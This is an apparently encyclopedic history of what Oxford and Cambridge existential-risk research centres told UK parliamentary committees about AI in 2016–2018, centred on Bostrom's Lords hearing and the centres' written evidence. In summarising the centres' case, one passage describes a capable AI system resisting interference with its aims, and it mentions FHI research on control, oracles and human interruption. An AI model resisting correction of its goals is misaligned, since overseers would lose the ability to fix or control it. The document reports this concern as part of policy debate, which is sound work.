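# Evidence from existential-risk research centres to the House of Lords AI Committee, 2017–2018

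## The Committee, the research centres and their earlier evidence to Parliament

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Committee) was a temporary committee of thirteen members of Britain's upper house, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. From June 2017 to April 2018 it studied the economic, ethical and social implications of artificial intelligence (AI). Three university research centres were among the many bodies that sent it evidence: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge. FHI and CSER studied threats to human survival, including advanced AI. In its final report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the Committee judged that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than machines that outthink people, though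 it took up some of what the centres had written about deliberate misuse of the technology.

### What a Lords select committee can do

A select committee is a small group of members appointed by the House to examine a subject. It can invite evidence from anyone, question witnesses in public, engage advisers and publish its findings. It cannot change the law, spend public money on its proposals or instruct a minister. By convention, the government answers its recommendations in writing, and it is free to reject any of them. The House then usually debates the report and the response together. Two ministers, Gyimah and James (2018), sent the response to the AI Committee's report to Lord Clement-Jones on 27 June 2018, ten weeks after the report was published. The public-sector news service WiredGov, in *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, told readers to expect a debate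 next.

Such a committee therefore works by persuasion and by obliging ministers to give their reasons in public. The Lords had set this one up for a single inquiry, and it dissolved once it had reported. Unlike a permanent committee, it could not call ministers back a year later to ask whether they had kept their promises.

The House appointed the Committee on 29 June 2017 and gave it until 31 March 2018 to report. Its members included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. On 19 July it published its *Call for evidence* (2017), with a deadline seven weeks later, on 6 September. The Committee wrote on the first page that answers "must not be any longer than six sides of A4", but on the last page it expressed only a strong preference for this limit and required a one-page summary from anyone who exceeded it.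 Respondents were therefore expected to fit any argument about the long-run future of machine intelligence, along with their other points, into a few pages.

The Committee received 223 written submissions. Between October and December 2017 it heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Members visited the AI company DeepMind in London, took a lesson in programming a neural network, and had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 16 November they met academics at CFI in Cambridge. The Committee ordered the report to be printed on 13 March 2018 and published it on 16 April.

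Anyone could send the Committee a written submission, which it could accept as evidence and then publish under a number beginning with AIC. Oral evidence was by invitation. Parliament publishes it as a transcript with numbered questions, starting with Q1 for the first question of the inquiry. Invited witnesses could hear members' questions and answer their doubts on the spot, which was not possible in a written submission.

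None of the eleven questions in the Committee's call for evidence mentioned human extinction, general AI or superintelligence. The first gave the most room to discuss long-term risk, because it covered how AI was likely to develop "over the next 5, 10 and 20 years", which meant up to 2037. In the second, the Committee asked whether the current excitement was warranted, and both sceptics and alarmed researchers could use that question to make their case. Question 8 concerned ethical implications, and a note beneath it listed safety together with privacy, consent, diversity and the effect on democracy. Question 10 was about whether and how the government should regulate AI, and question 11 was about what Britain could learn from other countries and international organisations. A research centre worried about catastrophe could therefore answer within the terms of the inquiry, but it had to raise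 the subject itself. The Committee had also asked for "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples, which are easier to provide for a biased recruitment program than for technology that does not yet exist.

### The three centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of that time, wrote its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He called the history an epitaph and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. The institute was small and studied a wide range of subjects, but by 2017 the public knew it mainly for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about what might happen if machines surpassed humans in general ability. Part of its money came from technology fortunes, and Elon Musk was one donor. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of the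 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given more than $14 million by the end of 2021.

CSER followed in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues later described the centre's subject as "risks that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse" in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to another Lords committee. These risks include engineered diseases and environmental breakdown as well as AI. Rees sat in the House of Lords, though not on the Committee. In *Artificial Intelligence?*, the London think tank The Entrepreneurs Network advised the Committee to keep an open mind about the long term and perhaps talk to its colleague Rees.

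CFI was the youngest of the three. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded it with a £10 million grant, and it opened in 2016 with Price as academic director and the philosopher Stephen Cave as executive director. Its researchers work only on AI, on near-term problems as much as long-term ones, and little of their writing is about extinction. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls CFI its "sister organisation". Staff of each helped with the other's submission to the Lords, so the two documents the Committee received from Cambridge came from overlapping groups of people.

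The centres' argument for worrying about AI runs roughly as follows. Researchers may one day build machines that match human beings in almost every intellectual task, and there is no obvious reason why progress should stop there. Such machines would act on a large scale and in ways too complicated for people to check step by step. Their owners would then depend on the machines having the right aims, but nobody knows how to specify human aims to a computer precisely enough, or how to verify that it has adopted them. A mistake might be impossible to correct, since a capable system has reason to resist interference with its aims. Research on the problem could take decades, so it should begin well before the machines exist. Each step is open to dispute, and the Committee's other witnesses disputed most of them, usually the first. The centres' case required only that the first step be likely enough,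 given how much was at stake.

### The terms of the debate, and the machines of 2017

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any risk of harm on a very large, possibly global, scale. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because a government may accept that AI could help somebody cause a catastrophe and still think talk of extinction far-fetched. Misuse (the deliberate use of AI to cause harm), accidents and loss of control over an AI system can each lead to either kind of disaster.

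The Committee used the government's definition of AI as technologies able to perform tasks "that would otherwise require human intelligence", and added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. It distinguished narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, perhaps better than any person, and can do nothing else, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the full range of human intellectual abilities. A superintelligence would far surpass those abilities. The Committee used "AI" to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise. This was reasonable for a report about hospitals, jobs and data, but it meant that the term did not ordinarily cover much of what most worried FHI and CSER.

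The Committee opened its report with an imaginary day in the life of a British citizen, with footnotes to products that were already on sale or nearly so. Phones woke their owners at a favourable point in the sleep cycle, voice assistants read out the news, mail programs sorted messages, and banks stopped suspicious payments automatically. Radiology software was coming into limited use, law firms could buy programs that found the relevant passages in a contract, and NatWest was trying out a customer-service character named Cora. Some uses were less welcome. People with little technical skill could put one person's face on another's body in a video, and a start-up had imitated the voices of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Most of these uses relied on deep learning, a technique in which many layers of simple processing units adjust their connections until similar inputs give consistent outputs.

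The most celebrated achievement came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo could only play Go. In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's phrase for such abilities, "specialised tricks", and observed that translation programs worked without understanding what a text meant. Members of either House who looked at the products available in 2017 would have seen little that resembled a general intelligence.

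### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The centres had made their case to the House of Commons a year earlier. The Commons committee, a permanent body of MPs that examines government science policy, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, after ministers had failed to produce even a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. One submission, ROB0052, came jointly from FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The coalition was somewhat narrower than it appears, because the Global Priorities Project was itself a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Tallinn had helped to found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute.

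On 24 May 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. He followed a panel of engineers and computer scientists who had been asked, with apologies, whether machines might get out of control as in the film *The Terminator*. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning answered that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought the question was a distraction from jobs and growth. When Graham Stringer MP pressed the panel on the more distant future, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK said only that it was notoriously hard to predict.

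Cotton-Barratt started from that uncertainty. He cited several surveys in which AI researchers had estimated when machines would reach human level in almost all domains. The average expert thought this as likely as not by some date between 2040 and 2050, and gave perhaps a 10% chance of its happening in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but they also know the technology better than outsiders do. His answer was far from Jennings's, though both witnesses were well informed and spoke on the same afternoon. The Lords' later call for evidence had a twenty-year horizon, which included the 2020s but ended a few years before the experts' even-odds date.

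He told the MPs that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that they should not try to write any. But because rules tend to stick once made, he said, Parliament should frame those it needed for the next few years so that they would survive "quite radical improvements in capabilities". He suggested that important decisions might always require a human being meaningfully in the loop. He also suggested, tentatively, that refusing to let machines decide to take lives might be a natural line to hold, even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term.

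He was firmer about research. Asked how to verify that a learning system is still doing what its makers intended, he replied that people knew how AlphaGo had learned Go but not how it thought about the game, and that better tools for understanding such systems would make it safer to give them autonomy. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked whether it was too early for this work. He conceded that it would be for most technologies, because research is easier once there is something to experiment on, but said AI was the exception because its possible effects were so extreme that it was worth trying to design ahead. He said that aligning a machine's actions with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, that reasonable people believed each, and that it would be a mistake to assume it was easy. He wanted the government to fund academic work on the question or study it internally.

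In the joint submission, the signatories had proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission, after the inquiry under Mary Warnock that examined the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s and led to a permanent regulator. The comparison was a shrewd choice for British politicians, because Warnock had dealt with a frightening technology in good time, and both science and public confidence had benefited. Jennings had praised the same precedent an hour before. Cotton-Barratt was less insistent in person. When Matt Warman MP asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt thought that the data ethics council the government was already planning might be about right for now, with the question to be looked at again in a few years.

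In October 2016 the Commons committee went further than that and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The committee considered sector-wide regulation premature but wanted scrutiny to begin at once. The commission would draw up principles for developing and applying AI and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit its progress. It would include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and members of the public. The MPs reported the centres' Warnock proposal just before making this recommendation, but they also cited a similar scheme from the innovation foundation Nesta, so the idea cannot be credited to the centres alone.

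Cotton-Barratt's evidence left a clearer trace in the MPs' wording. He had told them that Britain was "world-leading" in research on the long-term effects of AI and held "the intellectual leadership", and had named FHI, CSER and CFI as the only academic centres in the field that he knew of. The MPs concluded that the country was world-leading in considering the implications of AI and could provide "global intellectual leadership". But he had been speaking about machines of human-level ability and beyond, while the implications the MPs listed were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, all problems of existing systems. On general AI, they noted a continuing debate about when it might come, if ever, and quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others against dismissing it as science fiction. They repeated none of the survey dates in that discussion and made no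 recommendation about general AI.

On 21 October 2016, the Turing Institute wrote to the MPs about the proposed commission (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). The government's reply to the whole report appeared on 16 January 2017 and is now filed under the committee's later name, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). Genevra Richardson and Ottoline Leyser, who chaired a project on data governance for the Royal Society and the British Academy, responded three days later in a statement from the British Academy (2017). They welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. This fell well short of a commission, and none opened at the Turing Institute. By the time the Lords reported, ministers had instead announced an AI Council,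 a Government Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

### The parliamentary groups

The centres also reached members of both Houses through all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), which are informal associations of MPs and peers with a shared interest and have no official powers. Bostrom and Shahar Avin of CSER spoke about long-term AI risk at a meeting of the APPG for Future Generations in July 2018, three months after the Committee's report, so the meeting cannot have influenced it. The meeting is sometimes placed in 2017 because the APPG's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* dates it to 19 July 2017, the day of the Lords' call for evidence. The year is a slip for 2018. Cambridge students working with CSER created the group only in October 2017, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2018) announced its launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018. Another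 speaker, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, posted her text in July 2018.

The two centres had a free choice of subject when they addressed parliamentarians. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom saw a real chance of superior general AI within a few decades and named three challenges for policy: keeping such systems under human control, preventing an international race to build them, and avoiding wrongs to the machines themselves, since digital minds might come to deserve moral consideration before anyone had worked out how to tell. Avin asked at which point a government could control AI, and compared algorithms, computing hardware, data and skilled people. He thought algorithms were almost impossible to regulate because ideas spread. He thought hardware was far easier to regulate because it was unevenly distributed around the world,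 but governments knew too little about what it was being used for.

Their fellow speakers were not persuaded about general AI. Edward Felten of Princeton, a former technology adviser in the Obama White House, expected narrow systems to keep improving without any sudden take-off, and feared that people would lose control by building networks too complex to understand. Bryson objected to Bostrom's remark that AI safety had been taken seriously for only about five years. She wrote that engineers had worked on it for decades under the name of systems engineering, and that her own doctorate had been on the subject. Her objection has some merit as history, but it does not settle whether methods developed for aircraft and power stations would work for a machine more capable than its designers, which was the case Bostrom had in mind.

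One such contact took place during the Committee's inquiry. On 11 September 2017, five days after the deadline for written evidence, Miles Brundage, a research fellow in AI policy at FHI, gave evidence on the governance of AI to the all-party group on artificial intelligence in a House of Lords committee room. Bryson was on the same panel of eight. According to the Big Innovation Centre's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017), the meeting was chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, who opened the Committee's own hearings the following month.

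## Oxford's evidence: the Future of Humanity Institute's submission and Nick Bostrom's hearing

FHI sent the Committee a written submission, AIC0103, and its director, Nick Bostrom, then gave evidence on 10 October 2017 as one of the inquiry's first three witnesses. In the submission, FHI was open about its concern for the long-term safety of advanced AI. But at the hearing Bostrom, who was best known for his warnings about superintelligence, talked about search engines, Canadian research funding and health records, and mentioned neither human extinction nor the loss of control over machines.

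### The written submission

According to a quarterly bulletin from the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), Allan Dafoe produced the submission with Miles Brundage. Dafoe, an assistant professor at Yale, had taken a year's leave to work with FHI, where he was organising the strategy team and writing a research agenda. Brundage was finishing a report, with colleagues inside and outside the institute, on how to prevent the misuse of AI. Both worked mainly on policy and strategy, which FHI treated as separate from technical AI safety. The bulletin describes Bostrom as working on AI policy and advising "key actors", but does not name him as an author of the evidence.

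The Committee put the submission online with about 200 others on 11 October, the day after the hearing, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). The Committee in its report, Viscount Ridley at the hearing, and a writer at The Entrepreneurs Network each quoted or described parts of it. Four points can be reconstructed from these accounts, but not the reasoning behind each one or how much space FHI gave it.

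In April 2018 The Entrepreneurs Network described FHI's evidence as "explicit about long-term AI safety concerns", but did not repeat the arguments. FHI's other work at the time makes it fairly clear what such concerns meant there. *AI*, a case study the University of Oxford wrote for the national assessment of research, centres on how to keep a superintelligence beneficial, which Bostrom called the control problem. One of the ideas behind it is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's abilities and goals are independent. If that is right, a machine would not necessarily become more benevolent as it became more intelligent.

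In the summer of 2017 FHI's researchers were working on smaller parts of the same problem. Owain Evans and his colleagues had published a method in which a person stops a learning program from taking harmful actions while it is still exploring. Stuart Armstrong was studying "oracles", systems that would only answer questions, and systems that would change as little of the world as possible beyond their task. It is unclear from the description of Dafoe and Brundage's evidence whether they told the peers about such research or kept to the general worry.

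FHI also wrote about a more immediate danger, the automation of "spear phishing", which is fraudulent email tailored to its victim. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited AIC0103 on this. The subject fits what Brundage was writing about that summer.

Ridley read out part of FHI's proposal to government. FHI suggested that ministers could begin by "making a commitment to fostering AI research and development for the common good", and argued that this would "signal the UK's leadership in AI governance". The word "begin" implies that further steps were to follow, but Ridley stopped there with an "et cetera". Such a commitment would have cost little and bound nobody, so its value would have depended on how other governments, companies and researchers interpreted it.

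The phrase "common good" was already in use at FHI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Dafoe and Brundage applied the idea to AI research in general, so a minister could accept it without having a view on whether superintelligence was possible.

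Finally, FHI offered to support policy thinking on the subject. The day after the Committee published its report, The Entrepreneurs Network urged the Lords to take up the offer. The inquiry was over by then, so only ministers or another committee could have accepted.

### The panel of 10 October

The House of Lords transcript of the hearing runs from Q1 to Q8. Twelve of the Committee's thirteen members were present. Bostrom appeared with two computer scientists, Dame Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge, who ran the computer science department at Oxford and had been an AI researcher for 25 years. Hall was co-chair of a review of the AI industry for the government, and she had to decline several times to discuss its contents because it had not yet been published. None of the three was there to argue against AI, and only Bostrom had made a career of thinking about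 its extreme outcomes.

Ridley, a member of the committee, declared that he had travelled to Mexico the year before to debate with Bostrom.

Lord Clement-Jones opened by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". Bostrom's first example was basic research, because learning how to produce intelligence in a machine might shed light on the human brain. He also mentioned better search results and better-targeted advertising, and thought driverless cars might begin to affect society within ten years. On surveillance, he said that governments could search recorded speech and text far more effectively than before, and that China was already introducing facial recognition to monitor the public. He said autonomous weapons might be another important use within the decade. He added that the most exciting applications of a general-purpose technology are often not obvious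 at the start.

Hall remarked that most of Bostrom's examples were "pretty negative". She promised many benefits in health and in the discovery of knowledge, but also raised bias, accountability and job losses. As her comment suggests, Bostrom did name risks, although The Entrepreneurs Network later stated that he "didn't go into the risks" as a witness. The risks he named came from what governments and armies might do with fairly ordinary systems, and he gave each a sentence or two.

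Asked about the limits of the technology, Bostrom said that current systems were strong at recognising patterns but had "very limited ability to use reasoning and common sense" or to understand concepts and language. He thought it was an open question how far researchers would get with these problems in ten years. Hall agreed. Wooldridge added that AlphaGo could not explain how it played, which would matter once similar software made decisions with serious consequences for people.

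Bostrom was the least worried of the three about employment. Hall expected more jobs in the long run but thought most repetitive work would probably disappear within 10 to 20 years, and she wanted society to put more value on work that needs empathy, such as caring for old people. Wooldridge said jobs would be lost and new companies should offset the losses. He described himself as "more bullish than Nick" about driverless cars, which he thought could plausibly be on the motorways within five years and would be normal within twenty. Bostrom replied that it was not clear AI would be a dominant cause of job displacement over ten years. He thought offshoring or Amazon's effect on shops might matter more, so he favoured a general labour market policy over one aimed at AI.

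A person can expect AI to have little effect on employment by 2027 and still think it could end human control of the future some decades later. Bostrom gave the Committee only the first of these views, so the peers could reasonably have taken him for a moderate.

Two of Bostrom's longer answers were unrelated to safety. One was about national strategy. He said that Canada had seen American companies hire away its leading university researchers and had responded with a national AI programme worth 125 million Canadian dollars, followed within a month by about 170 million more from governments and industry for a new institute. Senior academics could earn half a million dollars a year at a technology company, he said, and keeping them in universities would take "something different from business as usual". He also said that, apart from DeepMind, Britain was at risk of losing its lead, which was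 the only time he used the word "risk" in the hearing.

The other answer concerned National Health Service (NHS) records. Baroness Grender asked whether people would one day say that Britain had sold a natural asset on the cheap. Bostrom doubted that the data was worth much for training a program once, since other countries held similar records and China had just put more than a million online for free. He thought continuing access was worth more, because any company that wanted to advise British patients would need it, which gave the NHS bargaining power. He suggested that better care and published research might be a better return than "every last penny" of the data's price.

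The University of Oxford later credited Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence with informing the Committee's recommendation to fund more PhD places in AI. The transcript gives this limited support. Bostrom spoke about keeping senior people in academia, but it was Wooldridge who asked for more PhDs with the right skills, and Hall who said the country should "go aggressively" for them.

### Wooldridge on general AI

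Ridley raised general AI early in the hour. Hall had spoken of machines that could learn without an expert's knowledge built in, while Wooldridge had written in his evidence that there had been essentially no progress on general AI. Ridley asked how the two statements fit together.

Wooldridge answered that all the real and exciting progress of the past decade had been on narrow tasks, such as recognising faces, which a program could learn from large numbers of right and wrong examples. He described general AI as "the big, nebulous dream of conscious machines". He acknowledged that his view might be provocative, and said that general AI was "not in sight at the moment", which did not make it impossible.

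Wooldridge had, however, conflated consciousness with general intelligence, and nobody at the hearing separated the two. FHI's worry depended only on machines being able to do what people can do with their minds, whether or not they had experiences. Believing that machine consciousness is distant is therefore no reason to think general intelligence is too. Wooldridge did have a separate reason for thinking so, the narrowness of existing systems, which was respectable in 2017.

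Lord Giddens called the claim "rather central" and asked whether the obstacle was one of principle. He cited the philosopher John Searle, who argued that somebody could follow a rulebook for exchanging Chinese characters and give sensible replies without understanding the characters. Giddens thought a machine would have to be an agent in the real world with a deep knowledge of human society to master meaning, and he did not see how AI "could ever get to that". Wooldridge suggested that Bostrom probably had something to say, and the chairman invited Bostrom to "treat this as a seminar".

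Bostrom answered the philosophical point. In older programs, he said, the letter A might stand for "apple", and the computer could draw logical conclusions about A, but it could not have recognised an apple. A modern program forms its representation of an apple from many pictures. Its designers can also build it into an agent that handles virtual apples in a virtual world, or into a robot that handles real ones. The symbol is then connected to sight and movement, as it was not in older programs. This replied directly to Giddens, because it described machines that were beginning to meet the condition he had thought out of reach. Searle could still reply that camera images and motor signals are only more symbols.

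Bostrom did not go on to dispute Wooldridge's statement that general AI was not in sight, offer a date or a probability, or say what might follow if machines did come to understand the world. Lord Levene then asked whether future generations would find these systems as obvious as his grandchildren found new software. In reply, Bostrom warned against the common mistake of seeing a robot do one task and assuming it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do. The warning was sound, and it fitted the Committee's picture of AI as a collection of narrow tools.

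### Regulation and the "machine intelligence era"

The Bishop of Oxford asked how the Committee should approach ethics, and whether some form of regulation was needed now or within the next decade. Hall and Wooldridge described the codes of conduct that computer science students already learn. Wooldridge was sure that Parliament should not pass a general AI law. He said it should look at particular areas such as health care and data protection, and added that insurers' interest in data from fitness trackers made him "slightly squeamish". The chairman asked Bostrom whether he agreed.

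Bostrom added that he had noticed at conferences that people in machine learning wanted their work to serve the social good, though they were not clear what that meant in practice. He thought this gave a foundation to build on, especially for the longer term and for the "more radical visions" of where complete success in AI would lead. He said people could perhaps start now to describe how AI might serve the common good and to "bake in that commitment". He wanted an understanding that "this transition to the machine intelligence era" had to be about more than the advantage of one corporation or one nation, and that it "should benefit all of humanity". He did not mean a law for the following year.

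This is the nearest Bostrom came to the subject of his book *Superintelligence*. The wording closely follows a principle in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, a list drawn up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. That principle, which resembles one in *Superintelligence*, is that superintelligence should be developed only "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Bostrom expressed the same idea without the word "superintelligence". He used nothing from the principle two places earlier on the list, which calls for planning for and mitigating "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact.

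A listener who knew FHI's work could have taken Bostrom's remark as a point about safety. If several companies or countries believe that the first to build a very powerful system will keep all the gains, each has a reason to hurry and skimp on precautions. A credible promise to share the gains weakens that reason. Bostrom had published on this kind of competition, but he did not explain the connection to the Committee, so his remark sounds like a plea for fairness.

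The trade press gave an even simpler account. FinanceFeeds based its headline, *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*, on the answers about legislation. AI Business described the three academics as "ecstatic" about what AI could do for the British economy and quoted Bostrom only once, from his opening list of applications.

### The moral high ground and the Warnock comparison

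Lord Holmes asked how far Britain should work with other countries, and whether it should try to lead. Hall saw an opportunity because, in her view, nobody was running science policy in the United States. Ridley then read out FHI's sentence about the common good and related it to British experience with reproductive technology. He said the Warnock report had let Britain announce that it had "sorted the ethical question" and invite researchers to come and work there. He asked whether Britain could get ahead of other countries by doing the same for AI.

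"Not exactly," Bostrom replied. He did not think that with AI anyone could "work out all the ethics and put them in place", but he said Britain could "occupy the moral high ground". It had several of the leading academics in the ethics and social effects of AI (he wondered aloud whether he should declare an interest), as well as a group at Cambridge, and DeepMind took the questions seriously, including at senior levels. He said many of the best researchers wanted to work for responsible employers and good purposes. A country that did things "right, responsibly, safely and ethically" would find it easier to attract them and so make faster technical progress.

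His reluctance is a little surprising, because a year earlier FHI had joined in asking the House of Commons for a commission on Warnock's model. The two positions can be reconciled, because the 2016 joint submission proposed ongoing examination of questions as they arose, whereas Ridley described an ethical settlement that the country could complete and then advertise. Embryology suited a settlement better than AI does. Warnock's committee could recommend a fourteen-day limit on research with human embryos, and that limit kept its meaning as techniques improved. It is hard to think of an equally clear limit for AI, whose main uses, as Bostrom had said at the start, might not yet be obvious.

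Still, Bostrom did not mention that Warnock had begun work before most of the technology existed, the feature of the precedent that best suited FHI's case. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a member of the Lords making this point in January 2026, recalling that the government had appointed her "long before many of the developments were really possible". In 2017 Ridley had offered the comparison as a way for Britain to compete, and Bostrom replied in the same terms, recommending safety and ethics to the Committee as a "comparative advantage". The word "safely" in that answer is his only reference to safety in the hearing.

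Wooldridge then gave the peers their clearest picture of AI as a danger to life. He proposed international co-operation on autonomous weapons, by which he meant crude devices rather than machines that would pick out a particular person and decide that he deserved to die. His example was a "flying landmine" made from a £20 drone, a camera, some explosive and a Raspberry Pi, which is a very cheap small computer. It would fly around London until it recognised any human being, and then explode. He said a smart master's student could already build one. Wooldridge thought general AI was out of sight, but this weapon would need only narrow AI and a malicious owner.

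With about two minutes left, Lord Clement-Jones took the last two questions together and asked each witness to name the most important thing to do. Bostrom recommended that Britain study Canada's strategy, open up government datasets responsibly, and employ people in the public sector who understood the technology well enough to deal with industry. Last, he returned to moral leadership, repeating FHI's written request that Britain base it on a long-term vision of AI that served everyone.

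### Why the hearing differed from the submission

In the transcript, nobody mentions extinction, existential risk, catastrophe or superintelligence, or discusses machines escaping human control. No document gives Bostrom's reasons for leaving these subjects out. Several features of the hearing may have contributed, and some can be checked against the record.

The ten-year framing is the best documented. The Committee had announced it in its public notice of the hearing, the House of Lords' *Do we know enough about AI?* (2017), although its call for written evidence had looked twenty years ahead. Bostrom plainly took the limit seriously. He began his first answer with "Over a one-decade timescale" and returned to ten years when he discussed driverless cars, the limits of current systems and jobs. He also had some reason to think that superintelligence would not arrive within that period. In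 a survey that The Entrepreneurs Network cited, researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within about 45 years.

But the framing explains less than it seems to. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs in 2016 that experts gave perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s, which is high enough to mention to a committee that has asked for the biggest risks of the decade. Several of the later questions were also not limited to the next decade. Giddens asked whether AI could *ever* master meaning, and the questions on international leadership and national strategy named no period. When the Bishop did refer to the next decade, Bostrom looked beyond it without being asked.

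The prepared questions probably had some influence too. The notice listed eight, about opportunities and risks, government policy, jobs, public data, ethics, other countries, public understanding and the media. None mentioned general AI or the long term. Lord Clement-Jones said he thought the witnesses had seen the questions beforehand, and witnesses who prepare answers to a list tend to keep to it. That Bostrom prepared this way is an inference. Advance notice can also give a witness time to decide where to raise a subject nobody has asked about, and the question "What are the biggest risks?" was fairly open.

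The session had one hour, from 3.45pm to 4.45pm, for three witnesses and a dozen members, and the chairman called it "incredibly high-speed". The lack of time may explain why the final answers were compressed, but it cannot explain the silence as a whole. Bostrom found time for the details of Canadian funding and the shelf life of medical data, and a warning about control would have taken two sentences. The chairman's invitation to treat the discussion as a seminar also came early, before time was short. Witnesses could send supplementary evidence afterwards to expand on anything they had said.

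The change of speaker does not explain the difference in emphasis. Dafoe and Brundage, not Bostrom, wrote the submission, but Bostrom was the one of the three with a bestselling book about the dangers of superintelligence, so his oral evidence should have been more alarming than the written evidence, not less.

The transcript best supports the remaining explanation, that Bostrom chose this emphasis himself. When Giddens asked about general AI, he had an opportunity to discuss it but talked about apples instead. When he raised the long term unprompted, he presented it as a question of shared benefit, and he ended on the same point. His reasons are a matter of conjecture. He may have judged that a committee meeting for the first time would act on a modest commitment but dismiss a warning about extinction, particularly with Wooldridge beside him and a practised opponent across the table. He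 may also have thought that the written evidence, which the members already had, covered the rest. He probably had not changed his mind, because nine months later he raised human control of advanced systems with the all-party group for future generations.

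## Cambridge's evidence and that of allied groups

The two Cambridge centres, CSER and CFI, presented their views in writing and at one meeting in Cambridge, for which the Committee published a short note instead of a transcript. Nobody from either centre was among the 57 witnesses whom the Committee questioned in public. Researchers at FHI, CSER and CFI account for seven of the 223 submissions in the Committee's witness list, and six of those came from Cambridge.

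The four groups that made a joint submission in 2016 did not do so again in 2017. Oxford and Cambridge wrote separately, and the other two signatories, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, do not appear in the Lords' list. Neither does OpenAI, the American laboratory founded in 2015 to build general AI safely.

### Simon Beard's submission

The Cambridge researchers raised catastrophic risk in AIC0150, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a submission led by Simon Beard, a philosopher at CSER. Beard credited five other people with additional input: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, Martina Kunz of CFI, and Andrew Ware of the University of New Hampshire. The Committee listed the submission under the names of Beard and four of the five, omitting Belfield and CSER, so looking up CSER in the witness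 list turns up only two later papers. CSER published a summary on its website on 20 October, nine days after the Committee released the first large batch of evidence.

Beard and colleagues divided the submission into three parts, each tied mainly to one of the Committee's questions: who gains from AI (question 4), its ethical implications (question 8) and the role of government (question 10). None of the parts centred on question 1, on how AI was likely to develop. This made some sense, because one can argue that future advances might be catastrophic, and that a government should think about them early, without saying when they will come. The MPs of 2016 had not used Cotton-Barratt's survey dates when they discussed general AI. But the choice also had a drawback. Wooldridge told the Committee on 10 October that general AI was not in sight, and Beard's summary contains no forecast to set against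 his.

The first part of the submission discussed the benefits AI could bring. It argued that the distribution of these benefits, as well as their size, should be "of primary concern" to the Committee when it assessed the technology. A government cannot tell from the total gain who will receive it. For example, at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, members later saw software that marked up a medical scan in 20 seconds, a job that takes a specialist between 90 minutes and two days. The benefit might go to patients as earlier treatment, to the health service as lower costs, or to the software's owner as profit, and the total could be much the same in each case.

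The submission began with the distribution of AI's gains, which answered a question the Committee had asked and acknowledged from the start that AI could do a great deal of good. Distribution is also connected to the rest of the submission, though Beard and colleagues do not draw the connection in their summary. If a few companies collect most of the gains from AI while everybody shares the risk of a disaster, those companies have a reason to accept more risk than the public would, so distribution affects safety as well as fairness. Bostrom's plea at the first hearing that the change "should benefit all of humanity" can be read the same way.

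The second part covered the potential for future advances in AI to pose catastrophic risk, and so made no claim that the products of 2017 could cause a catastrophe. It also used the term "catastrophic", which is wider than the "existential" in the centre's own name and was easier for a sceptical peer to accept.

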